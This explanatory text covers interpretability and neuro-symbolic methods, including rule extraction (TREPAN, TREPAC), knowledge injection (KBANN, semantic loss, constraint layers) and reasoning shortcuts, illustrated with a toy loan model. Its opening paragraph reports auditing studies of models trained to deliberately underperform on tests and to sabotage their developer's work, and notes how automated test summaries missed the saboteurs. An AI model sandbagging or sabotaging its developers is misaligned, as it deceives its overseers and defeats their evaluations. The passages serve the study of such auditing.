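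Other blind audits have also had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They did not use sparse autoencoders, and after follow-up experiments the researchers remained "largely divided" on how much the tool would have helped. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues gave an auditor three models they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. He classified all five correctly within two hours by reviewing records of their test conversations. The automated testing program alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries and averages left out the most incriminating examples. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result provides little evidence about whether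 an audit would catch models that conceal their aims.

### Whether explanations give control

Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations help developers fix models, because tracing a flaw to particular components allows a more targeted repair. This is plausible for the single loan unit, where an engineer who sees that the district has a weight of −2 can set that weight to zero. The score then becomes 4I − 2D − 1, and all 50 applicants of type 111 get their loans.

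The version with two hidden units is less straightforward. It computes h₁ = 3I − 3D + P and h₂ = I + D − 3P, and approves when their sum exceeds 1. Suppose the engineer finds the address in h₁ and deletes it, so the sum becomes 4I − 2D − 3P. The 50 applicants are still rejected, and the 100 district residents with a high income and low debt are now rejected too, because their sum has fallen from 2 to 1. The engineer was right that h₁ uses the address, but it counted in residents' favour in h₁, so deleting it made the network harsher towards the district.

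The bank could instead leave the network alone and enter every applicant as living outside the district. The address could then no longer affect any decision, however the network worked, so the bank would not need an explanation of the network to make this change. If the network also used the bank branch, the branch could still serve as a proxy for the address, so the bank would have to check for that.

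Concept bottleneck models link explanation and control more directly. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced them under that name in 2020. The first part of such a model predicts human-named concepts, and the second part computes the output from those concepts alone. A lender's model might read scanned documents, estimate whether an applicant has a high income, high debt and an address in the district, and then apply the loan score. If it mistakes a repaid loan for a current one, an officer can change "high debt" from 1 to 0. For an applicant whom the model had placed in type 111, this correction raises the score from −1 to 1, and the applicant gets the loan.

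Koh and colleagues tested the idea on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and became more accurate when the researchers replaced wrongly predicted concepts with the correct ones. However, these corrections came from labels in the datasets, and a loan officer using such a model would sometimes change a concept that was already right.

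The method also requires people to label the concepts in its training examples, which can be expensive. Correcting a concept changes one decision but not how the model weighs the concepts. The officer can fix a wrong debt record, but the model will still reject everyone of type 111.

A concept may also carry more information than its name suggests. The first part of the model usually gives each concept a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it learned to give 0.90 for high debt inside the district and 0.95 outside it. The second part could then use the difference to penalise district residents, even if the model had no concept for the address. An officer who read "high debt" would not notice this. If he replaced 0.90 with 1, he would also unknowingly erase the address information.

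Finding where a large language model stores information has not reliably shown where to change it. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues examined a popular method for locating facts in a language model's layers. They found that its results barely predicted which layer was best to edit, and that editing layers other than those it identified could work well. Their study covered only single facts and particular editing methods, so better methods of locating a mechanism might still help.

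*AuditBench* provides indirect evidence about broader traits. The researchers calculated the difference between a model's internal values for honest and dishonest responses, then added it to those of the models under investigation to make them more honest. This changed the models' behaviour, but their responses often included confessions to faults they didn't have. The investigating program's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% because it spent its time on these false leads.

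## Extracting symbolic rules from a trained predictor

Symbolic extraction tries to turn everything an opaque model has learned into rules that people can read, whereas most explanations cover only one output or one property that an auditor wants to check. If extraction worked perfectly, an engineer could study a neural network the way a physician could study MYCIN's rules.

### What counts as extraction

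Ciatto and colleagues define symbolic knowledge extraction as any algorithm that takes a trained sub-symbolic predictor and produces symbolic knowledge that reflects the predictor's behaviour with high fidelity.

The predictor must already be trained because the extraction algorithm learns from it. Fitting a decision tree to the bank's repayment records is ordinary machine learning, but fitting the same kind of tree with the network's outputs in place of the recorded outcomes is extraction. This is why Ciatto and colleagues can begin their list of extraction methods with a 1984 algorithm for learning trees from data.

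The output must be symbolic, which covers logical formulas, decision trees and even plain text. It should also work as a predictor, so that someone who has only the extracted knowledge can work out what the original would do with a new input, which a statement like "Income matters most" doesn't allow.

The definition sets no minimum fidelity, and there is no agreed threshold. The rule "approve everyone" matches the loan predictor for 55% of applicants, but hardly anyone would call that extraction.

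Extracted knowledge can take several forms. The table shows the loan predictor in four of them.

| Form | The loan predictor |
|---|---|
| Rule list, read in order until a rule applies | If income is low, reject. If debt is high and the address is in the district, reject. Otherwise approve. |
| Decision tree | Is income high? If not, reject. Is debt high? If not, approve. Is the address in the district? If so, reject; if not, approve. |
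| Decision table, with "–" for "either value" | 0 – – reject; 1 0 – approve; 1 1 0 approve; 1 1 1 reject |
| M-of-N rule | Approve if income is high and at least 1 of these 2 conditions holds: low debt, address outside the district. |

Rule lists are the most common form among the methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed. Lists, trees and tables differ mainly in layout, and a program can generally convert one into another. An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of its N conditions are true. Ordinary rules can express the same thing, but an M-of-N rule can be far shorter. For example, "at least 5 of these 10 conditions" would otherwise need 252 separate alternatives, one for each way of choosing five conditions from ten.

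A few methods produce oblique rules, which compare weighted sums of features with a cut-off. An oblique rule for the loan predictor might be "approve if 4I − 2D − 2P is greater than 1". This rule is symbolic by the definition, but it only writes out the original unit. A similar rule with a hundred features would be no easier to follow than the network.

### Querying the predictor and reading its weights

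Pedagogical extraction methods query the predictor and use only its inputs and outputs to find rules that would produce the same results. Nearly half of the surveyed methods are pedagogical, and in principle these can be applied to any predictor. Decompositional methods also read the predictor's internal values, such as a network's weights, so each is designed for a particular kind of model. Ciatto and colleagues expect decompositional methods to be more precise because they have more information. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) adds a third group, eclectic methods, which combine the two approaches.

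The loan predictor has only eight possible inputs, so an analyst can query it on all of them and tabulate the outputs. The output is "reject" in all four rows with a low income, so she merges them into one. She also merges the two rows with a high income and low debt, where the output is "approve" both times. This leaves the four-row decision table above. It matches the predictor on every possible input, so its fidelity is 100% for any mix of applicants. With thirty features, she would need more than a billion queries and would have to use a sample instead.

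An analyst who can see the weights needs no queries. Suppose another training run produced a single unit that approves an applicant when

3I − D − P − 1.5 > 0

With a low income, I is 0 and the sum can't exceed −1.5, so a high income is necessary. With a high income, the unit approves if 1.5 − D − P > 0, which holds unless D and P are both 1. The unit approves people who have a high income and either low debt or an address elsewhere, or both. The earlier unit, 4I − 2D − 2P − 1, gives the same rule. The rule leaves out how close a decision was, so an applicant of type 111 can't tell from it that she fell short by only 0.5 under this unit and by 1 under the earlier one.

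M-of-N rules suit this kind of reading because a unit adds up evidence and compares the total with a threshold. When several inputs have about the same weight, as debt and district do here, they are interchangeable, so the analyst only has to count how many apply.

Hidden units make it harder to read rules from a network. Craven and Shavlik note that several early methods assumed that every hidden unit behaves like a switch. In the loan network with two hidden units, the result can depend heavily on where the switch is set. The network computes h₁ = 3I − 3D + P and h₂ = I + D − 3P, and approves when their sum exceeds 1. If the analyst counts a unit as "on" when its value is above 1, h₁ is on only for people with a high income and low debt, and h₂ is on only for people with a high income, high debt and an address outside the district. The network approves an applicant exactly when one of the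 two is on, so the analyst recovers the correct rule.

If she had set the switch at 0, types 101 and 111 would look the same, with h₁ on and h₂ off, although the network approves one and rejects the other. The best rule she could write from those switches would have a fidelity of 82%.

### How TREPAN works

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, is the best-known pedagogical method. It builds a decision tree from a trained network and its training examples in five steps, repeating the last four as the tree grows.

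1. The network classifies every training example. TREPAN learns from these outputs and ignores the true answers.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where another question could improve fidelity most. It ranks each leaf n by f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the leaf agrees with the network.
3. It makes up extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the way to that leaf, and the network classifies them. An ordinary tree algorithm has fewer examples to learn from at each level, but TREPAN can always get more. It draws the value of each feature at random, according to how common that value is in the training data.
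4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's outputs. It then tries adding further conditions to turn the question into an M-of-N test, and keeps those that help.
5. It checks whether nearly all the inputs that reach each new leaf get the same output. If they do, the leaf is final. The algorithm ends when there is nothing left to expand or the tree reaches a size limit.

In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question and could use at most 15 questions. It made a leaf final once there was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it would get the same output. If every query to the predictor returns the same output, about 59 queries are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

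Suppose the bank runs TREPAN with its 1,000 applicants as the training examples. Income separates approvals from rejections best, so it becomes the first question. The network rejects everyone with a low income, so f is 0 for that leaf. Of the 600 people with a high income, the network approves 550, so f is 0.6 × 50/600 = 0.05 for that leaf, and TREPAN expands that leaf next.

The algorithm has 600 real high earners, so it generates another 400 and has the network classify them. Address is the best single test, but it doesn't fully separate approvals from rejections, because the network approves 100 of the 150 real high earners in the district. Adding debt gives the test "at least 1 of: address outside the district, low debt", which separates them perfectly. The finished tree has two tests and expresses the same rule that the analyst read off the single unit.

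TREPAN scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the predictor's output, so it keeps asking questions after income. A question about the address makes the outputs in the two resulting groups more uniform, even though "approve" is still the majority output in both. An analyst guided only by fidelity would have stopped at income, because splitting on the address doesn't change the majority output.

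### What TREPAN achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, finding promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene starts), recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. Each network had either no hidden units or one layer of up to 40. They compared the method with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data.

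| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in C4.5 tree | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

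(The numbers of questions are averages over several runs.)

The extracted trees were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned from the data, though for promoters the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising because both methods produce decision trees, and TREPAN is trained on the network's answers rather than the true ones. A likely reason is that the network had learned a better pattern than C4.5 could, and then provided as many examples of it as TREPAN needed.

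The size comparison is less clear because a TREPAN question can contain several conditions. If each condition counts separately, TREPAN's promoter tree has 23.8 conditions on average, while C4.5's has 11.2. TREPAN's protein-coding tree is still much smaller than C4.5's, with 36 conditions against 155. Craven and Shavlik use such counts to argue that their trees are as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but they didn't test this on readers.

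M-of-N questions also make TREPAN harder to apply when there are very many features. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees*, several later versions replace M-of-N questions with ordinary ones. Dancey and colleagues' version keeps TREPAN's way of making up examples but grows a standard tree from them.

### The state of the field

Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for only 27 of the 132 extraction methods they examined. Ten of the 27 were reusable libraries, and the other 17 were code for particular experiments. Anyone who wants to use one of the remaining 105 methods would probably have to program it from its description, which also makes published results harder to check.

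All 132 methods are for supervised tasks, in which a predictor learns from examples with known answers, and most handle only classification. Ciatto and colleagues knew of none for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, but they thought existing methods that only query the predictor could be adapted to it. The review by Stan and colleagues includes at least one method that comes close, TripleTree (2021), which uses a tree to describe the behaviour of black-box agents.

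Nearly all the rules are propositional, meaning they can only combine statements about a fixed list of features, such as "Approve if income is high." A general rule about a relationship between two people, such as "Approve if someone who guarantees the loan has a high income," needs first-order logic. Stan and colleagues cite seven studies published since 2020 that extract rules in at least a fragment of first-order logic, often from networks that process graphs.

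Stan and colleagues count 79 studies of extraction. The yearly rate rose slightly, from about 12 in 2020–2022 to 14 from January 2023 to June 2025. The plateau they report is based on the totals for those periods, 37 and 35, but the second period was six months shorter. Relative to other symbolic methods, extraction fell from 44% of the year's studies in 2021 to 23% in the first half of 2025. These counts are approximate because the categories overlap. For example, the review lists a 2020 study of biomarkers under injection in its taxonomy and under extraction in its section on healthcare.

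The same review criticises researchers for using different evaluation measures, which makes results hard to compare, and for seldom testing the extracted rules on people. Small changes in the data can also change a tree a lot, so a paper that reports one tree with high fidelity may not show how much the tree would vary with slightly different data. Stan and colleagues recommend reporting stability and size along with fidelity, and measuring fidelity separately for different groups.

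### Extraction from language models

Rules are much harder to extract from a language model than from a loan predictor, because a language model's input is text of any length and its output is usually text too. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) narrows the problem to models with two possible outputs. It presents TREPAC, which resembles TREPAN, and applies it in a case study of gender bias in models based on BERT, an early transformer language model. The tree needs simple questions about a text, such as whether it describes a nurse. Researchers must choose these questions in advance, and the tree can't show the influence of anything they leave out.

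TREPAC's main addition is a guarantee of a kind called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). It says that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the model on no more than a share ε of inputs. In the simplest textbook version, there are H candidate rules, and an analyst finds one that agrees with the model on all of m random queries. The guarantee then holds if

m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

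Three yes/no features allow 256 different predictors. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives 171 queries, which is pointless because eight queries cover every possible input. The formula is more useful with thirty features if the analyst considers only trees with up to 15 questions. There are fewer than 10³⁴ such trees, so the formula gives only about 1,600 queries, compared with more than a billion for the full table. However, there may be no tree of that size that agrees with the model on all the queries, in which case the analyst must allow larger trees or accept a weaker guarantee.

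Stan and colleagues also count some methods that generate explanations in ordinary language as extraction, including work on large language models. They warn that such text may be a rationalisation that doesn't reflect how the model works. Extracted knowledge should also work as a predictor, and this text often doesn't, since a paragraph about one answer may not let a reader predict the model's answer to the next question. Stan and colleagues list scaling formal reasoning to models of this size among the field's open problems.

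### Objections to surrogates

Rudin objects that surrogates may reach the same outputs as the model for different reasons. The rule that mentioned the eastern branch instead of the district is an example, despite its perfect fidelity. Garouani and colleagues report a similar criticism of LIME and SHAP, that they only approximate a model and fail to capture its nature.

Making up inputs can expose this kind of mistake. Suppose the bank's data include the branch as a fourth feature. The branch and the address always match among the 600 real high earners, so their data can't show which one matters. TREPAN also makes up 400 high earners, drawing the branch and the address separately, and the two don't match in about 174 of them. About 61 of those also have high debt, and the network rejects only the ones whose address is in the district. This is enough for TREPAN to choose the address over the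 branch. But drawing features separately also produces some people who could not exist, such as an 18-year-old with twenty years in the same job. The network's outputs for these people influence the tree, even though nobody will ever need those outputs.

Even a rule that matches the predictor on every possible input doesn't show how the predictor works inside. The single loan unit and the network with two hidden units give the same eight outputs, so queries would produce the same rule for both. That rule is all an applicant needs to find out which changes would get her a loan, but it isn't enough for an engineer who wants to edit the network, since deleting the address from h₁ made the network harsher towards the district.

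A bank can also avoid the objection entirely by using the extracted tree to make its decisions. The tree is then no longer a surrogate, and the reasons it gives are the real ones. In the four TREPAN experiments, the extracted trees were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but 1.1 to 10.8 points more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. This approach is close to what Rudin recommends, except that the bank would use an opaque model to help build the readable one.

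If the bank keeps the network, the tree's fidelity to it may fall when new kinds of applicants appear. Suppose the network also approves people with a low income if they have a guarantor, but only 1% of low earners have one. TREPAN would probably produce a leaf that rejects everyone with a low income, because its standard allows up to 5% exceptions. The tree would be wrong about 0.4% of all applicants. If the bank then advertised loans with guarantors and 30% of low earners applied with one, the tree would be wrong about 12%. A PAC guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because it only covers inputs from the same distribution as the queries.

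However, the bank can detect such a change quite easily by running the tree and the network on each new application and counting how often they disagree. This measures fidelity without requiring the bank to know who would have repaid. The bank could send the cases where they disagree to a loan officer and repeat the extraction when there are too many, as Stan and colleagues recommend when data change.

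Average fidelity can also hide low fidelity on the cases that matter most. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting rule lists, measures fidelity separately on the test cases that the network got wrong, because people often use explanations to understand a model's errors. The same figure can be calculated for TREPAN, assuming that each task had two possible answers. On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and exactly one of them was right each time. The network was 3.0 points more accurate, so only the network was right in 8.65% of all cases, and only the tree in 5.65%. The network was wrong in 9.4% of all cases, so the tree repeated only about 40% of its mistakes. An engineer using the tree to look for faults in the network would have missed most of them. On the heart-disease data, the tree repeated about 90% of the network's mistakes.

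Another objection is that an exact set of rules may be too long to read. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) extracted a decision tree for each layer of networks that classify small images of digits and clothes. The trees classified the training images with 100% accuracy at nearly every layer of the wider networks, but according to the paper, a tree gives a clear interpretation only if it is concise enough. Stan and colleagues find that for tabular data, extracted rules and trees often have both high fidelity and a manageable size. For images, the rules and trees tend either to become enormous or to cover only part of what the model does.

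Analysts can limit the size of the rule set and accept lower fidelity, as TREPAN does, or choose a more compact language such as M-of-N rules. Programs can still analyze a very long rule set. A short script could search a huge tree for every branch that tests the address and show an auditor where the address changes the output. This is easier than searching a network for the same information, but the findings describe the tree, so the auditor would have to confirm each one by querying the network.

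Finally, rules are useless if their terms mean nothing to the reader, as with the brightness of a single pixel. Analysts can write the rules in terms of larger units instead. The layer-by-layer trees, for example, test which hidden units are active. But then someone has to work out what each unit responds to, and in a distributed representation it may not respond to anything that has a name. Starting from concepts that people already use is more promising. Stan and colleagues cite research by Confalonieri and colleagues in which linking a surrogate's features to an organised vocabulary of the field made the explanations easier to understand. They also warn that matching such concepts to a network's internal values is often the hardest part. If the match is poor, the rules will be false even though people can understand them.

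## Injecting symbolic knowledge into a predictor

Symbolic injection is meant to make a predictor follow rules that people choose. Extraction, by contrast, doesn't change the predictor. If the extracted rules show that a bank's model rejects some high earners because of their address, somebody still has to change the model.

Ciatto and colleagues define injection as any algorithm that makes a sub-symbolic predictor either compute its outputs from given symbolic knowledge or keep them consistent with that knowledge. In their example, a lender has a rule that members of a certain minority should get loans if their income is above a threshold. After injection, the predictor should obey this rule, or at least break it as rarely as possible. The rules must be in a language that a program can process, such as logic, so telling a language model in plain English to follow the lending policy would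 not count. They must also cover the same inputs and outputs as the predictor.

According to Ciatto and colleagues, extraction reduces opacity, whereas injection aims at "bypassing the need for transparency". If a predictor follows rules that people trust, people know how it will behave and have less need to see how it works. This argument depends on how strictly the predictor follows the rules, which varies greatly between injection methods.

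Suppose the bank wants to inject the rule "if income is high, approve". The current predictor already approves 550 of the 600 high earners, a consistency of 91.7%. The bank could also report 95% by including the 400 low earners, because an if-then rule is logically satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. The predictor breaks the rule only for the 50 applicants of type 111, all of whom have the label "reject" in the bank's training records.

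### Building the network out of rules

One strategy is to build a network whose structure mirrors the rules. Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a well-known method of this kind, KBANN. It turns each rule into a unit. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and one that must be false gets −4. If n conditions must be true, the method subtracts 4 × (n − ½) from the weighted sum. For example, the rule "reject if debt is high and the address is in the district" becomes

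4D + 4P − 6

The sum is 2 when both conditions hold, and the logistic function turns this into 0.88. When only one holds, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.12. The unit's output is therefore close to 1 only when the rule applies. A rule can also use another rule's conclusion as a condition. These intermediate conclusions become hidden units, so each has a name and a meaning before training starts.

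KBANN then adds links with weights near zero for connections that the rules don't mention, and trains the whole network by backpropagation. Towell and Shavlik tried this on promoters, one of the DNA tasks later used to test TREPAN. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and a set of rules drawn from the biological literature. On their own, the rules did not recognise a single promoter. After training, however, the network built from them made fewer errors than an ordinary network. Vidal's lecture slides *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning* report 4 errors in 106 for KBANN and 8 for ordinary backpropagation.

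The rules helped most when there were few examples. With about 15 training examples, KBANN came within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80. An ordinary network needed more than 50 to get that close to its own final error rate. Towell and Shavlik also tested networks that had the structure of the rules but random starting weights. These did worse on new promoters, so KBANN's starting weights helped in addition to its structure.

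On a second task, finding the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA, KBANN again learned faster. But with the largest training set, its error rate was about two percentage points higher than an ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules for this task were too sparse to help much or kept the network from finding a very different solution.

KBANN is less useful to a bank that wants control over its predictor, because training can override the rules the bank injects. The rule "if income is high, approve" becomes 4I − 2, which approves every high earner before training. In the records, however, 50 high earners were rejected, so backpropagation lowers the weights on debt and district. A single unit can fit all eight rows of the loan table, so with enough training it will reject those 50 people again.

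Towell and Shavlik mention two ways to prevent this. One is to freeze some units, as they did for units that only define terms, such as a code letter that stands for either of two DNA letters. The other is to add a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, although they did not use this in their experiments.

### Penalising broken rules

Another strategy keeps the network's structure and changes the cost function used in training. Engineers add a term that grows as the outputs depart from the rules, and multiply it by a weight λ that sets how much the rules count compared with the data.

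Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive such a term. Suppose a network gives each of its yes/no outputs a probability pᵢ, and someone draws every output at random with that probability. The semantic loss of a rule α is the negative logarithm of the chance that the draw satisfies the rule:

L(α, p) = −ln Σ [ Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pᵢ) ]

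The sum runs over all combinations of outputs that satisfy α. For each one, the first product covers the "yes" outputs and the second covers the "no" outputs.

For example, a network classifying a traffic light might give "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.6, although a light can't be both. The permitted combinations are red only (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32), green only (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12) and neither (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). Their probabilities add up to 0.52, so the loss is −ln 0.52, or about 0.65. If the network lowered "green" to 0.1, the loss would fall to about 0.08.

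Many similar methods use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Xu and colleagues object that a fuzzy penalty can depend on how a rule is written. In one common fuzzy logic, the truth of "A and B" is the truth of A times the truth of B. If "approve" is true to degree 0.5, then "approve and approve" is true only to degree 0.25, even though the two statements mean the same thing. Semantic loss is the same for all equivalent ways of writing a rule.

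For an applicant with a high income, the bank's rule permits only one output, so the semantic loss is simply −ln p, where p is the probability of approval. For someone with a low income, the rule permits both outputs and the loss is zero. The ordinary cross-entropy loss for a past rejection is −ln(1 − p). The total for each of the 50 applicants of type 111 is therefore

−ln(1 − p) − λ ln p

Its derivative, 1/(1 − p) − λ/p, is zero when

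p = λ/(1 + λ)

| Penalty weight λ | Approval probability p | Decision for type 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | Reject |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Reject |
| 1 | 0.50 | On the cut-off |
| 2 | 0.67 | Approve |
| 9 | 0.90 | Approve |

The penalty works like an extra label that says "approve" and counts λ times as much as the real one, so the rule prevails only if λ is above 1. A bank that chose 0.5 would have a term for the rule in its cost function and a predictor that still rejected all 50 people. (The calculation assumes that the network is flexible enough to adjust p for this group without affecting anyone else.)

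The more consistently the records contradict the rule, the larger the weight λ must be. If the bank had approved a share r of these applicants, the best p would be (r + λ)/(1 + λ), and approval would need λ > 1 − 2r. With 20 approvals among the 50, r is 0.4 and any λ above 0.2 is enough. A weight that seems large enough for most groups may therefore be too small for the group for which the bank broke its own rule most consistently.

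Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on much harder rules. In one experiment, a network had to find the shortest route across a grid of 16 points after the researchers had removed some of the connections. Its 24 outputs indicated which connections to use, and the rule required these to form a path from start to finish. In another, a network was given people's rankings of six types of sushi and had to predict their rankings of four others. The rule required the output to be a valid ranking, with one type in each place.

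| | Outputs that obey the rule | Outputs that are entirely right | Single yes/no answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, ordinary training | 6.99% | 5.62% | 85.91% |
| Paths, with semantic loss | 69.89% | 28.51% | 83.14% |
| Rankings, ordinary training | 2.72% | 1.01% | 75.78% |
| Rankings, with semantic loss | 55.28% | 13.59% | 72.43% |

Both networks improved greatly but still broke the rule in 30% and 45% of cases. The researchers deliberately used simple networks and difficult rules, so these rates are not typical of easier problems. The results show that a network can still often break a rule injected through a penalty, even where the training labels never contradict that rule.

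A penalty can also help when labels are scarce, because engineers can calculate it for unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 100 labelled images. Adding the rule that every image shows exactly one digit raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty, which pushes the network towards confident answers without using logic, reached 96.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the logical form of the rule.

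### Giving the network knowledge as input

A third strategy converts symbolic knowledge into numbers and gives them to the predictor as additional input. Researchers usually do this with knowledge graphs, which are collections of simple facts such as "Acme owns Bolt". One common technique gives each company and relation a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers until Acme's list plus the list for "owns" is close to Bolt's. If Acme's list is (1, 2) and the list for "owns" is (3, −1), Bolt's should be near (4, 1).

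A bank could add the numbers for an applicant's employer to her income, debt and address. Its network might then learn that people who work for Acme's subsidiaries tend to default when Acme is in trouble, which it could hardly learn from the three yes/no features alone. But during training the network may give these numbers very little weight, and the method doesn't force its outputs to agree with any rule. Adding knowledge this way can make a predictor more accurate, but the bank has little control over it.

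### Guaranteeing a rule

Engineers can ensure that a predictor never breaks a rule by adding a final layer that permits only outputs satisfying the rule. One such layer removes the forbidden combinations and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. For the traffic light, the three permitted combinations had probabilities of 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing each by their total, 0.52, gives 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15, and the layer outputs the most probable combination, "red only". Without the layer, a program that output everything above 0.5 would have output both red and green.

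Such a layer works however badly the network performs, and engineers can also train the network with the layer in place so that the two adapt to each other. For the bank's rule, the layer simply approves everyone with a high income, whatever the network computes. All 50 applicants of type 111 get their loans, and engineers don't have to choose a λ.

The best-known test of whether networks need such help uses road scenes. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added logical requirements to a dataset of driving videos in which people had labelled the road users, their actions and their locations. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used the dataset with fuzzy penalties, gives two of the requirements: a motorbike cannot be a bus, and a traffic light cannot turn left.

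There are 243 requirements in all, according to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), a thesis that also describes the dataset. Six leading models of the time violated them in more than 90% of their predictions, although the labels they had learned from never did. With so many requirements, a high rate doesn't mean that each one fails often. If every requirement failed independently in 1% of cases, the chance that at least one failed would be

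1 − 0.99²⁴³ ≈ 91%

Giunchiglia and colleagues report that models can use the requirements to perform better, and that engineers can guarantee compliance.

The requirements in ROAD-R are facts that hold for every labelled object, such as that a traffic light is never both red and green, so enforcing them can only remove errors. ROAD-R leaves out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians don't always do so. The bank's rule that all high earners get loans is more like the one about pedestrians, since it describes what should happen and the records contradict it. Enforcing such a rule overrides the data, and whether that is an improvement depends on the rule.

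### How far the field has come

Ciatto and colleagues found runnable software for 60 of the 117 injection methods they surveyed, a much higher share than for extraction. Only 11 of the 60 were reusable libraries. Nearly all the methods are for neural networks, because engineers can shape a network's structure, cost function and inputs more freely than those of other predictors. Most date from after 2010, and the number of methods rose sharply after 2015.

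Less of the work concerns control than one would think from these numbers. Slightly more of the methods aim to manipulate symbolic knowledge than to help a predictor learn, for example by filling in missing facts in a knowledge graph. Nearly half of the methods take knowledge graphs as input.

In the more recent review by Stan and colleagues, 71 of the 273 studies are about injection, most often to satisfy constraints or make models more robust. Stan and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer injection when a property must hold "by construction". This advice suits layers that guarantee a rule, but not penalties, as the 30% of broken paths shows. They also ask researchers to report how often outputs satisfy the constraints, alongside accuracy. Until that is routine, it will be hard to tell whether newer methods break fewer rules than those of 2017 or 2022.

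### What consistency does not establish

Even perfect consistency with the rules is a limited reason to trust a model, partly because rules usually cover only some cases. A predictor that approved all 1,000 applicants would obey "if income is high, approve", because the rule doesn't cover people with low incomes. The bank could add rules until they covered every case, but then the rules would be a complete predictor and it could discard the network. Injection is useful when people know part of the answer and want the model to learn the rest from data. What the model learns from data is as opaque as before, so injection bypasses the need for transparency only within the scope of the rules.

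Obeying a rule can also make mistakes harder to notice. Every correct path is a proper path, so subtracting the percentage of correct outputs from the percentage of proper ones in Xu and colleagues' results gives the share that obeyed the rule but were wrong. With semantic loss, this share rose from 1.4% (6.99 − 5.62) to 41.4% (69.89 − 28.51) for paths, and from 1.7% to 41.7% for rankings. The ordinary networks were wrong more often, but checking whether the output was a path at all would catch nearly all their mistakes. The networks trained with semantic loss made many mistakes that such a check would miss.

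The most serious objection is that a model can satisfy every rule while confusing the concepts the rules refer to. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed this problem in 2023 and call it a reasoning shortcut. It arises when a network recognises concepts in raw data such as images and fixed rules then turn those concepts into an output, as in a concept bottleneck model with a hand-written second part. In their example, a self-driving car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop the car every time, so training does not correct the mistake. If engineers later put the same network into an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could hit pedestrians.

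A concept bottleneck model for loans could have the same weakness. Suppose a network predicts an applicant's income, debt and district from scanned documents, and a fixed layer applies the bank's current rule, which rejects high earners only if they have both high debt and a district address. The training data contain only the documents and the final decisions. Debt and district are interchangeable in this rule, so the network could learn to label people who live in the district "high debt" and people with high debt "in the district". All 1,000 decisions would still be correct and follow from the rule.

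The bank now decides to stop using addresses and changes the rule to "approve if income is high and debt is low", which should approve the 400 applicants of types 100 and 101. But the network's "high debt" actually means an address in the district, so the new system approves 450 people, all from outside the district, and rejects all 320 district residents. It gets 250 decisions wrong, and the address matters more than it did before, even though the rule no longer mentions it.

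Swapping the two concepts is only one of many shortcuts. If the network always identifies income correctly, it can fit the decisions perfectly as long as its output for debt and district is "both" only for people who have both. It can map each of the other three combinations to any of the three outputs other than "both", so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings fit the decisions, only one of which is the mapping the bank intended.

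Marconato and colleagues examine several remedies. Engineers can label the concepts in some examples, train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts, require it to reconstruct the input from its concepts, or build it to process each concept separately. For the bank, the table shows how many of the 27 readings would remain after each remedy.

| What the bank adds | Readings left |
|---|---|
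| Nothing | 27 |
| Correct concept labels for people with high debt outside the district | 9 |
| A requirement that each real combination gets its own report, so that a program can reconstruct it | 6 |
| A second task that depends only on debt, such as setting an interest surcharge | 4 |
| Correct concept labels for all three uncertain combinations | 1 |
| Separate networks, one that sees only debt records and one that sees only the address | 1 |

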